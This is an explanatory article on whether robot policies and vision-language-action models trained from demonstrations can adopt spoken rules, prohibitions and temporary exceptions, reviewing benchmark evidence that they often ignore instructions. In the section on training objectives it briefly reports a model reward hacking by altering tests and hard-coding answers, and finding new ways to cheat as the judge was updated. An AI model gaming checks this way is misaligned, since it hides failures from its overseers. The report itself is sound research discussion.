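# Can policies learned from demonstration take in spoken rules and temporary exceptions?

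## What it would mean for a trained policy to take in a rule

In machine learning, a policy is the function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a vehicle or a language model that operates a computer, and the function is usually a neural network whose numerical weights engineers set by training. Some policies learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another program doing the task. Others learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In both cases training fixes the agent's behaviour, but the people around the agent keep wanting new things from it after training ends. They would like to be able to change its behaviour, permanently or temporarily, by saying a sentence.

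Suppose a home robot was trained on several months of its owner's routine. The owner put the bins out every Thursday evening and set shopping bags down on the stove when the kitchen counter was full, so the robot now does both. One day the owner says, "Never put anything on the stove." Some weeks later the owner says, "This Thursday is a holiday, so put the bins out on Friday, then go back to Thursdays." The first instruction is a prohibition with no end date. The second is a temporary exception, meaning the robot should depart from its usual behaviour for a limited time and then return to it.

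### How a policy gets its behaviour

Write *s* for the situation the agent observes, *a* for an action and *θ* for the network's weights. The policy π(a | s, θ) is then the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The simplest way to learn it from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes as learning the mapping from states to actions directly, with no explicit model of the reward. Training becomes a prediction problem: given the situation, predict what the demonstrator did. For a set of *M* recorded pairs and a finite list of actions, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the loss that training makes as small as possible, here averaged over the pairs:

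$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j, \theta)$$

If the policy gives probability 0.9 to taking the bins out on a recorded Thursday evening, that pair adds about 0.11 to the sum, compared with about 2.3 at probability 0.1. For continuous actions such as joint movements, the usual loss is the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements.

That formula doesn't include the demonstrator's reasons, or anything the owner says, unless speech is part of *s*. If a robot's only inputs are a camera image, a clock and its own joint angles, telling it the stove rule cannot change the probabilities it computes.

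Cloned policies also have trouble with unfamiliar situations. A small error takes the agent somewhere the demonstrator rarely went, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound. This problem is called covariate shift. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it is milder than older theory implied. Their upper bound on how far the clone falls short of the demonstrator grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the older bound grew with its square. The result assumes the logarithmic loss above, one set of weights shared across time steps, and a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. But even a clone that matched this owner perfectly would put bags on the stove. Obeying an instruction can itself take the robot into situations missing from the recordings, such as a Friday evening with a bin in its gripper.

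A common remedy for covariate shift is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches and engineers train a new policy on the enlarged dataset. An owner could teach the stove rule this way, one correction at a time, but that would mean retraining the policy, which a spoken rule is meant to avoid.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on a score instead of recorded actions. The agent receives a reward *r* at each step, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, to maximize the expected total, J(π) = E[Σ r]. The agent learns whatever behaviour the reward favours, including behaviour its designers did not intend.

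Language-model agents belong in the same discussion because they get their behaviour in the same two ways. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training a model to predict the next token of human text is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company then trained the part of the system that does agentic work, first with a short supervised phase on filtered recordings of an earlier version of the model solving tasks, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The reinforcement learning used over 100 million attempts in four weeks. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) describes a similar order of training for an agent that searches with text and images. Its supervised loss covers only tokens the model generated,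 not tool outputs or prompts inserted along the way, so it explicitly separates action from situation.

So a language-model agent, unlike the robot with only a camera and a clock, already has an input that can receive a rule, but the rule may not change what the agent does.

### Habits and rules

An owner recorded putting the bins out on fifty Thursdays could be following any of several rules: "every Thursday", "every Thursday that is not a holiday", "the evening before the truck comes" or "whenever the neighbours' bins are out". The recordings fit all four as long as the rules gave the same days throughout the months of recording, so they don't show whether the day had to be Thursday.

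The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's general version of this problem. A sceptic suggests to someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 that by "plus" they always meant "quaddition", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum they have done fits both. Kripke was challenging the idea that there are any facts about meaning. The problem with the bins arises even if the owner had something definite in mind, because the recordings do not reveal it.

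The same gap appears in the mathematics of inferring aims from behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a given policy can be optimal for infinitely many reward functions. The simplest example is a reward that is always zero, which makes every policy optimal. Some researchers try to recover unstated restrictions anyway. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as inferring the implicit constraints that experts adhere to. The idea is sensible, because a demonstrator who could have done better by taking a shortcut but never did may have been forbidden to take it. But the inference needs an assumption about what the demonstrator was otherwise trying to achieve. Scobee and Sastry's method also can't learn a constraint that any demonstration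 violates, so one recorded exception on a holiday Friday would be enough to prevent it from learning "never on a Friday".

Behaviour cloning does not attempt this inference. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) pointed out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that it learns which observations go with the expert's action, not which ones caused it, so giving the policy more information can make it perform worse. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists well-known instances, including a driving policy that receives its own speed as an input and learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and treats such errors as a continuing hazard of imitation. The home robot may have learned to put the bins out when the neighbours do. In the holiday week the neighbours put theirs out on Friday, the robot does the same, and the owner wrongly concludes that it followed the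 spoken instruction.

A group can behave regularly without following a rule. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) compared a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with its rule that men bare their heads in church. An observer could record the same regularity in both. Where there is a rule, though, people treat a departure as a fault and accept it as a good reason for criticism, and at least some of them regard the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. People can also have a good reason for a regularity without having a rule. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, repeats an example from Hart's critics in which people generally stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road, though no rule says they must. Adams thinks the critics misread Hart, who on this reading was distinguishing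 regular behaviour from rule-following and was not offering a full theory of rules. The robot case needs only that distinction.

A policy by itself is on the habit side of this line. It gives probabilities for what the agent will do, but those probabilities don't mark any action as obligatory. A robot can still follow a rule without having anything like Hart's critical attitude, because the owner holds the standard and can compare the robot's behaviour with it. The stove rule is in force from the moment the owner states it, even though the recorded behaviour at that point conflicts with it.

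### A rule in three parts, and five tests

The comparison requires a definite rule, which can be written as a condition, a demand and a period in force. For the stove, the condition is that the robot is holding something within reach of the stove, the demand is not to set it down there, and the period runs from now until the owner withdraws the rule. For the holiday, the condition is that it is Thursday or Friday evening, the demand is to leave the bins in on Thursday and take them out on Friday, and the period is this week. The closing words of the holiday sentence, "then go back to Thursdays", are also the first statement the robot has received that Thursday was more than a coincidence.

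Call the policy before the sentence the old policy. Each of the five tests below compares it with the policy's behaviour afterwards.

| Test | What it measures | Stove rule | Holiday exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The policy acts on the rule after hearing it | Bags that would have gone on the stove go elsewhere | Bins stay in on Thursday and go out on Friday |
| Generalization | The policy applies the rule to new wordings, new situations or new kinds of rule | A cake tin stays off the stove too | "Collection is a day late this week" has the same effect |
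| Persistence | The policy keeps to the rule for as long as it is in force | The stove is still clear in six months | An instruction given on Monday still holds on Friday |
| Reversion | The policy returns to its earlier behaviour when the rule or exception ends | Applies only if the owner withdraws the rule | Next week's bins go out on Thursday |
| Interference | Unwanted change to behaviour the rule does not concern (less is better) | The robot still unpacks the shopping | Laundry keeps its usual day |

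To tell whether a policy has adopted a rule, we need to know what the old policy would have done. Hart pointed out that if someone would have done the same thing without an order, it is unclear in what sense they obeyed it. Many laws forbid things that most people would never think of doing. Similarly, a robot that never used the stove would comply perfectly with the stove rule, but this would not show that it had adopted the rule. Trials are informative when the old policy would have broken the rule, and they should be run both with and without the sentence. This would identify the robot that was following the neighbours' bins, because it would act the same way in both cases.

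No single test means much on its own. A robot that ignores its owner gets full marks for reversion and interference because its behavior never changed. A robot that stops moving whenever it enters the kitchen will keep the stove clear for years, but it will do none of its other jobs there. Prohibitions are especially easy to satisfy in this useless way, so a low count of violations should always be reported with a measure of how much ordinary work the robot still did.

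Generalization can mean three things, each more demanding than the last. The first is handling new wording, so that "keep the stove clear" works as well as the original sentence. Performance can drop even here. In *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2020), Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues trained a simulated arm on synthetic commands to pick up cups and pour from them. It succeeded in 84% of pick-and-pour sequences with instructions generated by a program, but its success rate was 64% when people phrased the instructions freely. The second is applying the same rule in a new situation, such as to an object the robot has never carried or in a kitchen with a flat glass hob. The third is following a new kind of rule. A policy that has learned from many examples to keep away from places someone names might still do nothing useful with "close the fridge before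 you answer the door", which concerns order, or "ask me before you throw away any paper", which requires an action rather than forbidding one. Success with rephrased sentences is poor evidence that a policy can follow new kinds of rules, an ability an owner relies on when saying something nobody anticipated.

### When obeying has to start early

Interference is the hardest of the five to define. The obvious definition, that behaviour should change where the rule's condition holds and nowhere else, is too strict.

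Suppose the robot is in the hallway with heavy shopping, its grip will last another minute, and every surface in the kitchen except the stove is full. The condition does not hold yet, because the stove is out of reach. But if the robot continues to the kitchen, it will have to use the stove or drop the bags. To obey, it has to turn towards the dining table while still in the hallway.

Scobee and Sastry formalize this. Imposing a constraint removes the forbidden actions from those available in each state. This may leave some states with no permitted action, so an agent that respects the constraint must also avoid any action certain to lead to such a state. They remove those actions too, which can leave further states with none, and repeat the step until nothing changes. The removed actions can include some that are many steps away from the stove.

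Under a better definition, a change counts as interference if the old policy, continuing from that situation, would have followed the rule anyway. The detour to the dining table is not interference when the counter is full, because the old policy would have taken the bags to the stove. If the counter is empty, the same detour is interference, because the old policy would have put the bags on the counter.

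This definition still allows too much. On a day when the counter is full, it would let the robot leave the shopping in the car, since that also keeps the stove clear. In Scobee and Sastry's construction, the agent pursues its old reward with fewer actions available, which gives a natural standard for how much change is enough. A cloned policy comes without a reward, so someone has to judge which parts of the old task mattered. Chance adds another difficulty, because the exact procedure assumes that each action has one known result. Scobee and Sastry say that the meaning of a dead end is less obvious when results are uncertain. A robot that avoided every action that could possibly end at the stove might never bring in the shopping, so a usable definition has to allow a small probability of a breach.

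### Where a rule can enter

There are four places to put a rule, and they differ in what a change of rule costs.

A rule can enter a policy through its input. Stepputtis and colleagues write their policy as π(v, I), a function of a verbal instruction *v* and an image *I*, and contrast it with goal codes that designers must fix before training and cannot modify after deployment. A new sentence is easy to supply, and deleting it is an obvious way to end a rule. But an input affects behaviour only if training made the actions depend on it. Reflection AI gave its model a setting for how much to reason, varied that setting during training, and withheld the reward for correctness from attempts that exceeded the limit, and the model learned to adjust how much it reasoned. A policy that could predict its demonstrations well enough from the image alone may have learned to ignore the sentence.

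A rule can also be put into the training objective. To stop its model from passing coding tasks by altering the tests or hard-coding the expected answers, Reflection AI had a second model judge the solutions that passed. Any solution flagged as cheating scored the same as a failed attempt of equal length. The company had to update the judge's criteria during the run as the model found new ways to cheat. This method builds the prohibition into the model's learned behavior, which may make it durable, but it would be far too expensive for a temporary exception such as moving the bins to Friday for one week.

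Engineers can also add a rule to the trained network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples, or by editing it, which means making a small, targeted change to its weights or internal activations. The rule then doesn't need to be stated in the input. But the weights that lead the policy to move bags to the stove may also serve other tasks, so the change could interfere with those tasks, and ending the rule means undoing the change.

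The last place to put a rule is outside the policy, in a check that tests each proposed action and blocks or alters any that break the rule. The owner can switch the check on and off without changing the network, and it works even on a robot that takes no language input, provided someone has translated the sentence into a test the check can run. However, a check that examines only the next movement will allow every step down the hallway towards the kitchen and block only the last one, leaving the robot at the stove with its arms full and nowhere to put the bags.

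## Policies that take an instruction as input

A rule given through the input is cheap to change, but the policy may have learned to ignore it.

### From a sentence to a movement

In 2020, Stepputtis and colleagues trained a simulated arm to follow instructions such as "grab the blue cup." The program looks up each word in a table of 30,000 common English words, which stores 50 numbers for each word's meaning. A small network condenses these into 32 numbers for the whole sentence. An object detector finds the things on the table and records what each one is and where it appears in the image. The policy scores how well each object matches the sentence, turns the scores into probabilities, and averages the objects' descriptions using those probabilities as weights. If the blue cup scores high, the average is mostly a description of the blue cup. The policy then adds the 32 sentence numbers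 back in, because a word like "some" or "everything" affects how the arm pours rather than what it reaches for. A controller computes a trajectory from the result and recomputes it at every time step.

Two features of this design pushed the network to use the sentence. The simulator put random assortments of objects on the table, so the scene alone was not enough to determine the task. The training loss also had a term that penalized the network for giving the wrong object a high score.

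Most recent robot policies that accept instructions are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on many images and texts, and train it further to output movements. The network processes the camera images and the words together as one sequence of tokens. OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion weights, produces movements the way a language model produces words. It divides each dimension of a movement into 256 steps and represents them with the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-Plus*).

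Newer models often have a separate module for movement. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that joins a vision-language model with 4 billion weights to an "action expert" with 860 million. The action expert takes the larger network's internal activations as input and outputs a short sequence of movements. The prompt can include the overall task ("clean the kitchen"), the current step ("open the fridge door"), a picture of how the scene should look shortly, and labels for speed and quality.

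A typical VLA has no labelled intermediate step like the 2020 arm's object scores, so it has to learn how to use the instruction mainly from the loss on its movements.

### Why training can leave the sentence unused

Suppose a company trains a robot on two tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. A mug and a plate are always on the table. The company recorded one task at a wooden table and the other at a white one.

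| | "Pick up the mug" | "Pick up the plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden table | 50 demonstrations | 0 demonstrations |
| White table | 0 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |

One policy that fits these data uses only the table, picking up the mug at the wooden table and the plate at the white one. Another ignores the table and follows the instruction. Both give probability 1 to every recorded choice, so both have a behaviour-cloning loss of zero, the lowest possible. They differ when someone at the wooden table says "pick up the plate". The loss is a sum over recorded pairs, and none has that combination, so training doesn't determine what the robot will do.

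Now suppose one of the 50 demonstrations at the wooden table shows the plate being picked up, with the matching sentence. A policy that ignores the sentence can do no better than give the mug probability 0.98 and the plate 0.02. Treating each demonstration as a single choice, that policy's average loss at the table is −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02), or about 0.10, while a policy that reads the sentence can still reach zero. If the demonstrations were split 25 to 25, the lowest average loss without reading the sentence would be ln 2, or about 0.69. How much a policy can reduce its training loss by using language therefore depends on how often the same scene appears with different instructions.

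In general, write *v* for what the robot sees, *ℓ* for the instruction and *a* for the action. The most that reading the instruction can reduce the loss is

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) = I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Here H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. It is 0, 0.10 and 0.69 in the three versions of the wooden table. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), *LangForce* (2026) and *APT* (2026) all derive this bound. *LangForce* concludes that when the bound is near zero, the model cannot learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. This conclusion is too strong, because the policy that follows the instruction and ignores the table also has zero loss. A bound near zero shows only that using the instruction can reduce the training loss very little.

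When a policy can fit the demonstrations using either the scene or the instruction, there are reasons to expect it to rely on the scene. *APT* argues that a policy without language is the simpler function, so training that starts from a random action module is biased towards it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a VLA typically receives dozens of language tokens alongside hundreds or thousands of visual ones. The recordings also favour vision, even where one scene has many tasks, because once the arm is moving towards the plate, the image shows which task is under way. These are only tendencies, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that different architectures trained on the same data can differ in how prone they are to relying on the scene instead of the instruction.

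Some policies rely too heavily on the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that the instruction can override what the robot sees, so the robot repeats a familiar movement or goes to a familiar location from the demonstrations. One would also expect this if the demonstrations don't settle whether the policy should rely on the instruction or on what the robot sees.

### Changing the sentence and keeping the scene

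Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes to the starting positions. The researchers built variants that separate a change of wording from a change of task, and ran OpenVLA and two Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5, for 50 episodes per task. Success fell to as low as 0.0% when objects moved or the task changed, even if the new task used familiar parts. Replacing "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with random letters barely changed the trajectory. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove, and could turn the stove on, consistently failed when one instruction combined the two.

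Fei and colleagues tested ten models on instructions reworded by a language model, including one that called a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". The rewording reduced success by 25 percentage points on average, less than almost any other disturbance they tried, and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. The models might have understood the new wording, or they might have been ignoring the instructions. To check, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its performance on the suite about picking up different objects barely changed. When they instead changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, the models' success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task.

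*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, which is higher than the older models scored. But rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct action, so a policy that ignores language can also score well. High scores on reworded instructions are therefore weak evidence that a policy generalizes even to new wordings, the lowest grade of generalization.

Fang and colleagues repeated the blank-instruction test on three models. The table gives success rates in percent.

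| Policy | All suites, normal instruction | All suites, blank | Goal suite, normal instruction | Goal suite, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 97.9 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 95.8 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 98.0 | 10.2 |

LIBERO's goal suite shows whether a model uses language, because its ten tasks share a single scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. A robot that did the same task every time would score about 10%. The models learned to use language there. In much of the rest of LIBERO, the scene revealed the task, so OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 could succeed without the instruction. The derivation predicts this pattern, which means that a model can follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another.

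The same researchers then wrote 50 new, physically possible tasks for LIBERO scenes and ran each one 50 times. Both models they tested usually completed the old task from training instead. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of trials, completed the new task in 13.2%, and completed the old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old task in 78.6%. These are fair tests of adoption because the instruction asked for something different from what the old policy would have done.

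A lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain why the robots failed at new tasks, since they often performed old tasks instead. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up and kept the new instructions the same. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could do some of these tasks but had been going to the familiar object instead.

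The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. After training on "put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", it often added the banana when told to move only the apple. Similarly, the home robot might learn a routine but be unable to stop halfway through it on request.

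More varied demonstrations help. Going from one to two raised success with the left cup from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10, and success at putting a cup in a basket from 2 in 10 to 8 in 10, though success with the right cup did not improve. *CAST* (2025) applies this idea more generally by adding different instructions and actions for the same observation, on the grounds that a model won't use labels if it can predict the action without them.

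It is also possible to strengthen the response to language without retraining the policy. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7% with ω = 1.5 and a separately trained vision-only network to supply the action without language. The method amplifies the policy's existing response to the sentence, so it has no effect when the sentence makes no difference to the action.

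A policy can respond to an instruction and still do the wrong thing. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes policies that react to the instruction and track objects visually, yet select a familiar behaviour that no longer accomplishes the task. A car that always turned left would pass every trial that asked for a left turn, so *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, pairs alternative instructions for the same situation and gives credit only if the model carries out both. Its results show that good driving and success on single instructions do not establish that language reliably controls the model.

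### Telling a robot how to do its task

All of these tests measure whether the robot picks the right task. A rule usually leaves the task unchanged and restricts how the robot does it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies something close to this. It distinguishes instructions about what to do ("put the carrot on the plate") from instructions about how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end").

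Another model watched failed attempts by five VLAs on a simulated arm and wrote a correction for each one. Each attempt was then rerun from the same starting state with the correction, with a reversed version that gave the opposite advice, or with no advice and a new random seed. The table shows how many failures became successes under each condition.

| Policies | New seed, no advice | Correction | Reversed correction |
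|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The plain retry did better partly because the corrected attempts kept the random seed that had already failed. Correct versus reversed advice is a cleaner comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. When a second model gave the robot step-by-step advice throughout the task, success fell by about 13 points for the general models and 17 for the other two, so the extra words seem to have acted mostly as noise.

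Park and colleagues blame the training data for robots' failure to follow corrections. Robot datasets usually attach one sentence to a whole recording, so the sentence identifies the task but doesn't vary with how the arm moves. They kept the same demonstrations and changed only the text, describing each segment's movements separately. In about 84% of episodes, robots trained on these descriptions moved in the direction a correction specified, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. The new descriptions didn't consistently raise task success, however, and no model was reliable on a new set of tasks with harder instructions, where success depended on the instruction, such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier.

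π0.7, which Park and colleagues did not test, had a much richer version of this training. Its data describe individual steps and also record how well and how fast the robot did them. Ai and colleagues report that it follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen, and that a person can talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a new task for it. This is generalization to new situations and to new combinations of skills, beyond what earlier VLAs could do. The coaching works one step at a time, though. For the robot to do the task alone afterwards, the company fine-tunes a second policy on the coached sessions.

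### Networks that do generalize from instructions

There is good evidence that a written instruction can get a network to produce behaviour it never practised. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, trained small networks on 50 simulated laboratory tasks, such as pointing towards the stronger or the weaker of two signals. A frozen language model converted each written instruction into numbers that the network took as input. Many of the tasks have similar inputs but need different responses, so H(ℓ | v) is large and the network has to use the instruction.

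The researchers trained networks on 45 tasks and tested them on the other five. The best network got 83% correct on its first attempt at a new task. A control network that received an arbitrary code for each task got 39%, which was possible because all the tasks share some requirements, such as waiting before responding. When the researchers held out several related tasks at once, the best networks still got 71% and 72%. Substituting the instruction for a different unseen task hurt the best networks most, so they were relying on the content of the instructions.

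The networks' internal activity provides part of the explanation. In one task absent from training, the networks had to point towards the weaker signal in one sensory channel and ignore the other channel. They had trained on the stronger-signal task in both channels, but on the weaker-signal task only in the other channel. In the best network, changing the instruction from "stronger" to "weaker" shifted the internal activity in about the same direction for either channel, so the new instruction produced activity close to what the task required. That network scored 82% on this task. A network using a version of GPT-2 lacked this common direction and scored 6%.

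This is strong evidence that a network can follow new wordings, on which the best one averaged 97%, and new combinations of practised parts. It doesn't show that a network can follow new kinds of rule, because each unseen task had similar tasks in training. All the networks also did worse on instructions with an "if" clause, which matters here because every rule has a condition. The inputs were a few simulated signals, which are much simpler than a camera image of a kitchen.

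*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to control real robots. A vision-language model takes images of the scene and the user's request, and generates a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which a vision-language-action model (VLA) then carries out. It generates a new command every second, or as soon as the user speaks. To train the vision-language model, the researchers cut demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and used another model to generate requests that could have led to each one. For example, the request before picking up a KitKat might be "Can you get me something sweet?"

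The robot's habit when clearing a table was to put everything away, but it could obey "clean up only the trash, but not dishes", and it could leave pickles out of a sandwich when the user mentioned an allergy. Over 20 trials per task, a human judge who did not know which system was running rated the two-level system's commands over 40% more accurate than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, in the same role. A single VLA trained on the same invented requests often went back to clearing everything. Without the invented requests, even the two-level system ignored restrictions and included forbidden items.

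Shi and colleagues also had a human expert write the short commands, and the VLA then performed almost flawlessly. The other systems failed mostly because they chose the wrong skill, and a language model above the policy can improve that choice.

### Choosing a skill and obeying a rule

*Hi Robot* comes closest to what the owner wants. It handles requests in new words, including restrictions on a task the robot already knows, and applies them to the objects in front of it. It enforces "no pickles" by never issuing the command to pick up pickles, which works because picking up pickles is a separate, named skill that can be left out.

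The stove rule is different because the robot has no single "use the stove" skill. It has skills for putting down shopping bags, cake tins and clean pans, and each can end with the object on the stove or somewhere else. To obey the rule, the robot has to keep every skill but change where some of them put things, even when it is asked to use them for reasons nobody has thought of yet. None of the experiments above tests a standing rule like this across many unrelated tasks.

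The derivation also shows why a VLA is unlikely to learn this ability from ordinary demonstrations. A standing rule *k* can be added to the policy's input, next to the task instruction. But if the rule is empty in every recording, there is no uncertainty about *k*, so reading it cannot reduce the loss, and training does not determine how the policy responds to an actual rule. Varying the task instructions does not fix this. The data would need to include the same scene and task under different rules, with movements that differ as a result.

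A language model above the policy might supply some of what is missing, since it may already be able to infer that "never put anything on the stove" applies to a bag of shopping. It could replace "put down the bag" with "put the bag on the dining table". But the VLA below must then follow that command even though the kitchen looks exactly as it did on all the days the bag went on the stove.

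## Prohibitions given to robot policies

"Put the bowl on the plate" gives a robot a result to bring about. "Do not put the bowl on the stove" only rules one out. Suppose a robot can complete any one of ten tasks in a scene, or none of them, and write *G* for these eleven outcomes. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, describe an instruction by the set *A* of outcomes it allows:

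$$\text{"do } c\text{"}: \; A = \{c\} \qquad\qquad \text{"do not do } f\text{"}: \; A = G \setminus \{f\}$$

The command allows only one outcome, while the prohibition allows ten, including doing nothing. A policy that obeys the prohibition therefore needs something else, such as a habit or another instruction, to determine what it does.

A prohibition has to name the action it forbids, so "do not put the bowl on the stove" contains the command "put the bowl on the stove". In training, those words were paired with demonstrations of a bowl ending up on a stove. If no training sentence contains "not", a policy that ignores the word fits the data as well as one that understands it.

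A robot could obey most prohibitions by standing still, but the training data for VLAs rarely include examples of this. *Leap-VLA* (2026) points out that the data consist entirely of successful demonstrations, which leaves the models with no way to idle or abstain.

### Forbidding a whole task

Srivastava and Aqlan tested a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's goal suite, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one scene. Software checked all ten goals at every step, so it recorded which task the robot carried out even if the instruction hadn't asked for it. With plain instructions, the robot succeeded in 78% of 352 attempts. In another 120 attempts, the instruction forbade one of the tasks, and the robot carried out the forbidden task in 95 of them (79%).

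In the other 25 attempts (21%), the robot completed nothing. It failed to complete anything about as often when given plain instructions to do a task (79 of 352 attempts, or 22%), so these 25 attempts don't show that it obeyed the prohibitions. It never responded to a prohibition by doing one of the nine permitted tasks.

The experiment used five phrasings of the prohibition. The robot did the forbidden task in 27 of 30 attempts with "not", 27 of 30 with "do not", 16 of 20 with "you must not", 13 of 20 with "never" and 12 of 20 with "don't". In 92 cases, a prohibition and a plain instruction concerned the same task from the same starting state, which allows a fairer comparison. The robot did the task in 76 of these cases when forbidden and in 81 when asked. The rate was 5 percentage points lower with the prohibition, with a 95% confidence interval from a 14-point reduction to a 3-point increase.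 The prohibitions may have had a small effect, but one far too small to rely on.

Forbidding a task may even be worse than saying nothing. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six other trained policies blank instructions in the same scene. Most of them kept doing the same one or two tasks, and the task that each starting state came from was completed in at most 9% of attempts. If OpenVLA behaves similarly, forbidding a task raises the chance that it does the task from under one in ten to about four in five. This comparison is indirect because Srivastava and Aqlan did not test blank instructions.

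Probes are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. One probe, applied to OpenVLA, had to distinguish "not" from equally short neutral additions to the instruction. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 100% at the fourth of the network's 32 layers, 87% at the sixteenth and 76% at the twenty-eighth (guessing would give 50%). Another probe estimated which of the ten tasks the robot was going to do. Through layer 28, it gave the named task a probability of at least 0.73, whether the instruction was to do the task, to "please" do it, or not to do it. When the instruction named a different task, the original task's probability fell to 0.05 or less.

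So the network registers "not", but the word doesn't change the goal. Srivastava and Aqlan could sometimes change the goal and redirect the robot by editing the network's activations.

People also correct a robot by replacing one instruction with another, as in "no, put it on the plate instead". This gives the robot a new goal, which should be easier to follow than a prohibition alone. In 285 attempts, the instruction changed partway through, always to another task with the same object. The robot followed the new instruction in 35% of them, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. Success ranged from 0 of 24 to 24 of 24 depending on the pair of tasks, and later switches worked less often. One likely reason is covariate shift, since the demonstrations never show an arm abandoning a half-finished task.

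These results come from one model in one simulated scene, and none of the ten instructions used for its further training contained a negation. Unlike the stove rule, each prohibition covered a whole task, and the robot had nothing else to do.

### Adding a prohibition to a command

An instruction can ask for one thing and exclude another. Four of the 50 simulated tasks in *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) use such instructions. Each adds a negation about an irrelevant object to the ordinary command, as in "put the carrot on the plate, not the towel". The table gives success rates in percent.

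| Policy | Plain command | With the negation |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Magma | 27.7 | 14.2 |
| π0, fine-tuned | 46.5 | 22.2 |
| π0, fine-tuned with paraphrased commands | 55.2 | 33.0 |
| π0, with no earlier robot training | 63.2 | 39.2 |

These robots still succeeded in a fair share of trials, while OpenVLA usually did what it was told not to do. But the tests required different things. A policy that ignored everything after the comma would put the carrot on the plate and count as successful, so success here is not evidence that the policy understood the negation. The drop shows that the change disrupted a task the policy could already do. Training π0 on paraphrased commands hardly reduced the drop.

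Some of the drop in success with negated instructions probably comes from the scene rather than the wording. When told to put orange juice on a plate, fine-tuned π0 moved a wrong object in none of the plain trials and in 78% of the trials with a negation. But it also did so in 78% of trials in a separate test that placed an orange nearby and used no negation. Without the orange juice task, its average success still fell from about 52% in plain trials to 30% in trials with a negation.

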